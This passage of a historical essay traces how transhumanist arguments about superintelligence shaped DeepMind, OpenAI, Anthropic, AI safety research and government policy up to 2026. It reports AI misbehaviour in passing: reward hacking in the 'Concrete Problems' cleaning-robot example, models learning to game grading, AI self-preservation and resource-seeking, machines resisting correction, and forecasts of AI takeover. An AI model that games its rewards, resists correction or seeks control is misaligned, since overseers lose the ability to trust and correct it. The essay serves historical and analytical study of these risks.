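Thiel, who also gave money to the Singularity Institute, was DeepMind's first major investor. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), he provided £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. So people from the transhumanist network helped DeepMind get started. Thiel's investment doesn't show that he accepted their warnings, since he had long complained that technology was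 advancing too slowly.

### Bostrom's book

Bostrom took the arguments from the mailing lists into a university. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He kept in contact with the movement after he became an academic. *New Q&A by Nick Bostrom* records that he answered questions about AI and existential risk from the Oxford Transhumanists in October 2011, while he was working on *Superintelligence* (2014).

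In the book's acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Hanson, Sandberg and Drexler, who had all taken part in the transhumanist discussions. He also thanks Hassabis, Legg, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, the textbook's other author. This is good evidence that the two groups were exchanging ideas before the book made the subject respectable.

The book also kept some of the lists' assumptions. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces its central division between friendly and hostile superintelligence to Yudkowsky's work of 2001. Pueyo, an ecologist, objected that this makes the danger a technical problem of giving a machine the right goals and leaves out the economy in which companies build it. He imagined that programmers had solved the technical problem, and then examined what a company keeps from its output:

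retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − replacement of equipment − taxes

Companies that keep more of their income can grow faster and displace the others. If machines run the companies and governments barely interfere, as Pueyo assumes, competition will push wages, dividends and taxes towards zero. Even the owners may then lose, although every machine did what its company wanted. The result depends on his assumption about governments, but his example shows why obedient machines are not enough to protect people. It also supports Carrico's complaint that the transhumanists left out politics.

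### OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai" (reprinted in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman was teasing a critic who thought OpenAI might kill everyone, so he may have been exaggerating.

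In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in "Machine intelligence, part 1" that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the second part, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

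OpenAI also needed people who could build AI, and they mostly came from elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman "stalked" Ilya Sutskever to persuade him to join. Sutskever had studied neural networks under Hinton and helped create AlexNet. Altman recalled that "it's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that pursuing it could end a career. This makes the transhumanists' influence more plausible, because few others were then encouraging anyone to take AGI seriously.

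Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discussed the arguments in person. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of him, Karnofsky and Steinhardt questioning Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Amodei expected a company, probably Google, to build a system within 10 or 20 years that saw about as well as a person. He thought nobody would understand exactly how it worked, but he doubted that an AI containing such a part would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with learned parts that only described the world, but much more worried about parts that chose actions, especially when the system could rewrite itself.

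Steinhardt asked why statistical testing could not make an AI safe. Yudkowsky answered that if 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel all worked, he would put the chance of the next one being faulty below 1 in 1,000. A standard formula, (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), gives 1 in 1,002. But this estimate holds only if the next item comes from the same barrel. An AI that has become superintelligent would face choices it never had during testing, so its earlier successes would be weak evidence of how it would handle them. Earlier in the meeting, Steinhardt had doubted that builders must design for safety from the start. He thought that the more safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety.

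The transcript shows that Amodei knew the institute's case eight years before Anthropic's launch and disagreed with part of it. The institute also influenced an investor in AI companies, Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, recalled in an interview for Edge that he sold his shares to eBay in September 2005. In a conversation with Karnofsky that the two edited jointly (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, which he considered by far its most important contribution. He later invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million.

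### Earlier and separate origins

The main ideas were older than the transhumanist movement. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines might replace people as the dominant beings on Earth. Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a 1951 lecture and said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960) that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

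Good argued similarly in 1965 that the first machine smarter than people would be the last invention they needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi anticipated the argument about complex human values in "Can Robots Be Moral?" (1974). He reasoned that programmers could make a robot perfectly safe only if they knew everything people would want, including in situations that had not yet arisen.

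In 1970 Good also proposed an association to study what such machines would mean for society, but no lasting field of research followed. The ideas were available for decades but had little effect. The transhumanists' main contribution was to keep discussing them, connect them to one another and pay people to work on them. Without this help, researchers might still have taken up the subject once AI became powerful, though probably later.

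Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded before the online arguments of the 2000s, but he later drew on the transhumanists' work. The first edition of his textbook with Norvig, published in 1995, ended with that question. The third edition, published in 2009, discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

Hinton came to the worry mainly through his own research. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had begun to think digital minds might learn better than brains. A thousand copies of a neural network can each study different material, then combine what they have learned by sharing changes to their internal numbers. People have to share knowledge through language, at perhaps a hundred bits a sentence, while a large network contains billions of numbers. This argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves or on a machine that rewrites its own code.

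However, Hinton had heard the older arguments. "The Doomsday Invention" (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes the two men talking at a meeting in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but he already thought that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The shift in his position by 2023 seems to have been about how soon the problem would arise, and advances in AI probably did more than Bostrom to change his mind.

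### Why academics stayed away

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, was one of the first prominent academics to analyse the singularity in detail. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he wrote that the idea should interest philosophers and AI researchers but had mostly been discussed on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggested that academics had been put off because the idea seemed speculative, and he thought this was a shame. He said that an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit had prompted him to think further about the subject.

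Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in steps that critics could attack one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above people as people are above mice:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before long.

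Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers was also careful about dates, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the paper, explains that he thought an explosion was possible even if general intelligence was not a single, measurable thing. It also covers his proposals for making the outcome good, such as copying a machine from a human brain so that it would at least start with something like human values.

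The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 responses, so academics were willing to discuss the argument when a respected colleague presented it clearly. But this doesn't show whether they had objected to the transhumanists themselves or to their writing. The writing was a problem even for Goertzel, who had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject but found no clear argument for the institute's main fear.

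### Karnofsky's criticism and the new name

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the most influential outside assessment of the institute in May 2012. In "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", he advised donors not to support it. He thought even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous if its designers made a mistake. He also thought the institute's forecast depended on more specific assumptions than its supporters realized.

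His most original objection was that an AI could be a tool instead of an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but it doesn't drive the car. A very capable AI might calculate the best plan and leave people to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that people may be unable to check a plan from something much smarter than they are. He also pointed out that hardly anyone had proposed this design before, so it was unfair to blame the institute for not answering it.

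Later events support part of each position. The first widely used language models answered questions and left people to act on the answers, much as Karnofsky had imagined, so tool AI was possible. But nobody had a strong enough reason to stop there, and companies turned the models into agents because customers will pay for a system that does the work itself.

Karnofsky also criticized the organization itself for having few endorsements from impressive outsiders, few achievements and too little doubt about its own reasoning. Muehlhauser accepted much of this and said the institute was improving. Neither man treated the transhumanist background as the main problem, and most of Karnofsky's complaints would have applied to any small charity with large ambitions.

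The arguments reached a major funder, Open Philanthropy, partly through a small group of friends. Karnofsky, who led it, explained in "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About" (2016) why he now considered the risks of advanced AI a priority. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 that year and granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. On its page about the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI.

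In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The institute said it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had bought the Summit a month earlier, though people often describe the change as an attempt to sound more respectable.

The change in the institute's work is better evidence that it was seeking credibility. Muehlhauser told Open Philanthropy that autumn that "the traction with academia we get is much greater with technical research" than with research on strategy. He also hoped that technical problems would attract exceptionally clever people, who could then think about strategy. He was starting a reading group on Bostrom's draft for some of them. Steinhardt doubted that the mathematicians the institute was recruiting had the best skills for the job.

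### From the singularity to engineering

Bostrom deliberately dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*, complaining early in the book that people used it in many confused senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He used narrower terms such as "intelligence explosion" instead. The change helped with clarity as well as reputation, since Hanson's 1998 discussion had failed largely because nobody agreed on what "singularity" meant.

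Russell went further in removing the science fiction from the argument. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him saying that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He argued that a machine's goals may not match human values, which are hard to specify, and that a capable machine will act to preserve itself and gain resources. The second claim is close to Omohundro's, so Russell changed the presentation more than the argument.

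A speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that AI researchers and people who worried about AI mostly did not talk to each other. Some researchers feared that the warnings would hurt their funding, and each side thought the other was crazy or reckless. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought the two groups together in Puerto Rico. Hassabis, Sutskever, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk attended.

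"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, turned the worry into a research programme. The paper describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as its main example:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers a mess so that it can no longer see it, instead of cleaning it up.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn what its owner wants although the owner can check only some of its work.
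- **Safe exploration:** it tries new ways to mop but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in an office and now has to work in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the field's founding papers, said that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. But four of its six authors had earlier contact with Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei and Steinhardt had questioned him in 2013, Christiano had worked on mathematics that came out of one of the institute's workshops, and Chris Olah had appeared at the 2012 Summit as one of the young people Thiel was funding.

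The researchers did not necessarily take the problems of distributional shift and side effects from Yudkowsky. His barrel example illustrates distributional shift, but statisticians had already studied such shifts for years. Engineers had also worried about side effects long before anyone discussed superintelligence.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that much of AI safety belongs to this older engineering tradition. They selected 383 papers from the 2,783 they found in databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. The number of papers per year had grown since 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. The most common subject was errors caused by noisy or unusual data. The least common of their eight categories was "undesirable behavior", which includes machines that resist correction or change their own code. These subjects are the closest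 to the transhumanists' concerns.

The review's method partly explains this result. It searched for words such as "robust", a common engineering term, and left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers without peer review, where much of the work on superintelligence appears. The review therefore shows that the transhumanists did not create AI safety as a whole, but it can't show how much they influenced the part concerned with losing control of AI.

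Fisher and Severini argue that writers who avoided the movement's language may still have shared its view of history, in which transformative AI is coming and people can only prepare. Amodei was still concerned with presentation in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), where he avoided the term AGI because of its "sci-fi baggage" and warned that talk of uploaded minds and space travel made people take the subject less seriously. He nevertheless predicted that AI might compress a century of medical progress into five to ten years, a forecast that many Extropians would have welcomed.

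The word "singularity" has since become easier to use. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that Hassabis told an audience in June that people would look back and see they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". By then he had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, so listeners were unlikely to see him as a member of a fringe group.

### What researchers believe

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about how dangerous advanced AI might be, as well as when it might arrive. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical answer was 5% or 10%. Most respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

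The surveys also covered Russell's version of the argument. In 2016, 39% of respondents called the problem he described very important or one of the most important in the field. In 2023, 54% did. This suggests that the argument had become more persuasive, although the large advances in AI over those seven years could alone explain the rise.

For "Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?" (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with the arguments. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Omohundro and Russell's claim that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Concern about catastrophe had evidently spread much further than the transhumanists' reasoning for it. Researchers can also worry about catastrophe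 for other reasons, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease.

The least concerned experts in Field's survey knew the fewest of these ideas. Reading the arguments may have made people worried, or people who were already worried may have read more of them. The sample was also small, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

No published study appears to measure how the arguments' transhumanist origins affected their credibility. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that a focus on extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, but they did not measure this. A fairly easy experiment would be to have researchers rate the same argument, telling half of them that it came from engineers and half that it came from a transhumanist mailing list. The difference between the groups' ratings would show the effect of the source. Without such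 a test, nobody can say whether the reframing of 2013 to 2016 won people over or whether better AI would have done so anyway.

### Governments and the warnings of 2026

Politicians mostly heard the arguments from scientists and company leaders. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Sutskever and Amodei all signed it. Fisher and Severini note that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded within two weeks. He said the alarm about AI was loudest "from the developers who designed it" and called on the world to take their warnings seriously.

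Guterres relied on the signatories' expertise, although several of them had first encountered the idea through transhumanists. The signatories were experts, but they knew more about how AI works than about what a superintelligence would do. Fisher and Severini add that Guterres presented a disputed view as though experts agreed on it.

Politicians could also misunderstand the argument. At a US Senate hearing two weeks before the statement, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs and did not explain that he had been writing about extinction.

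In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models. In 2024 the American institute appointed Christiano, who had once worked on MIRI's mathematics, as its head of AI safety.

By 2026 the most prominent warnings came from inside the industry. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories numbered about three times the Extropians' paid-up membership in 1995. They could also see unreleased systems that people on the mailing lists could not, though their greater number doesn't show that they were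 right.

In November Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's "'Sock puppets'" (November 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

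Christiano's argument resembles Yudkowsky's example of a machine that prefers pictures of smiles to happy people. Yudkowsky had to imagine the machine, but researchers can now watch models cheat on tests. Such cheating supports the claim that training can produce the wrong goals. It is much weaker evidence for a takeover within three years, because models would also have to become capable of defeating human opposition.

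Hinton's agreement is some additional evidence because he reached his concern largely by a different route, but it is weaker evidence than a fully independent judgment would be. He had known Bostrom's arguments for years, and both men were responding to the same recent progress.

As the people warning about AI changed, critics found a new reason to distrust them. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen, who in 2023 accused some of them of being "self-interested opportunists" who wanted regulation to keep out competitors. When Amodei proposed new laws for leading AI companies in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge deserves attention when a chief executive proposes rules for his own industry, but it does not fit Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, or Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to stop.
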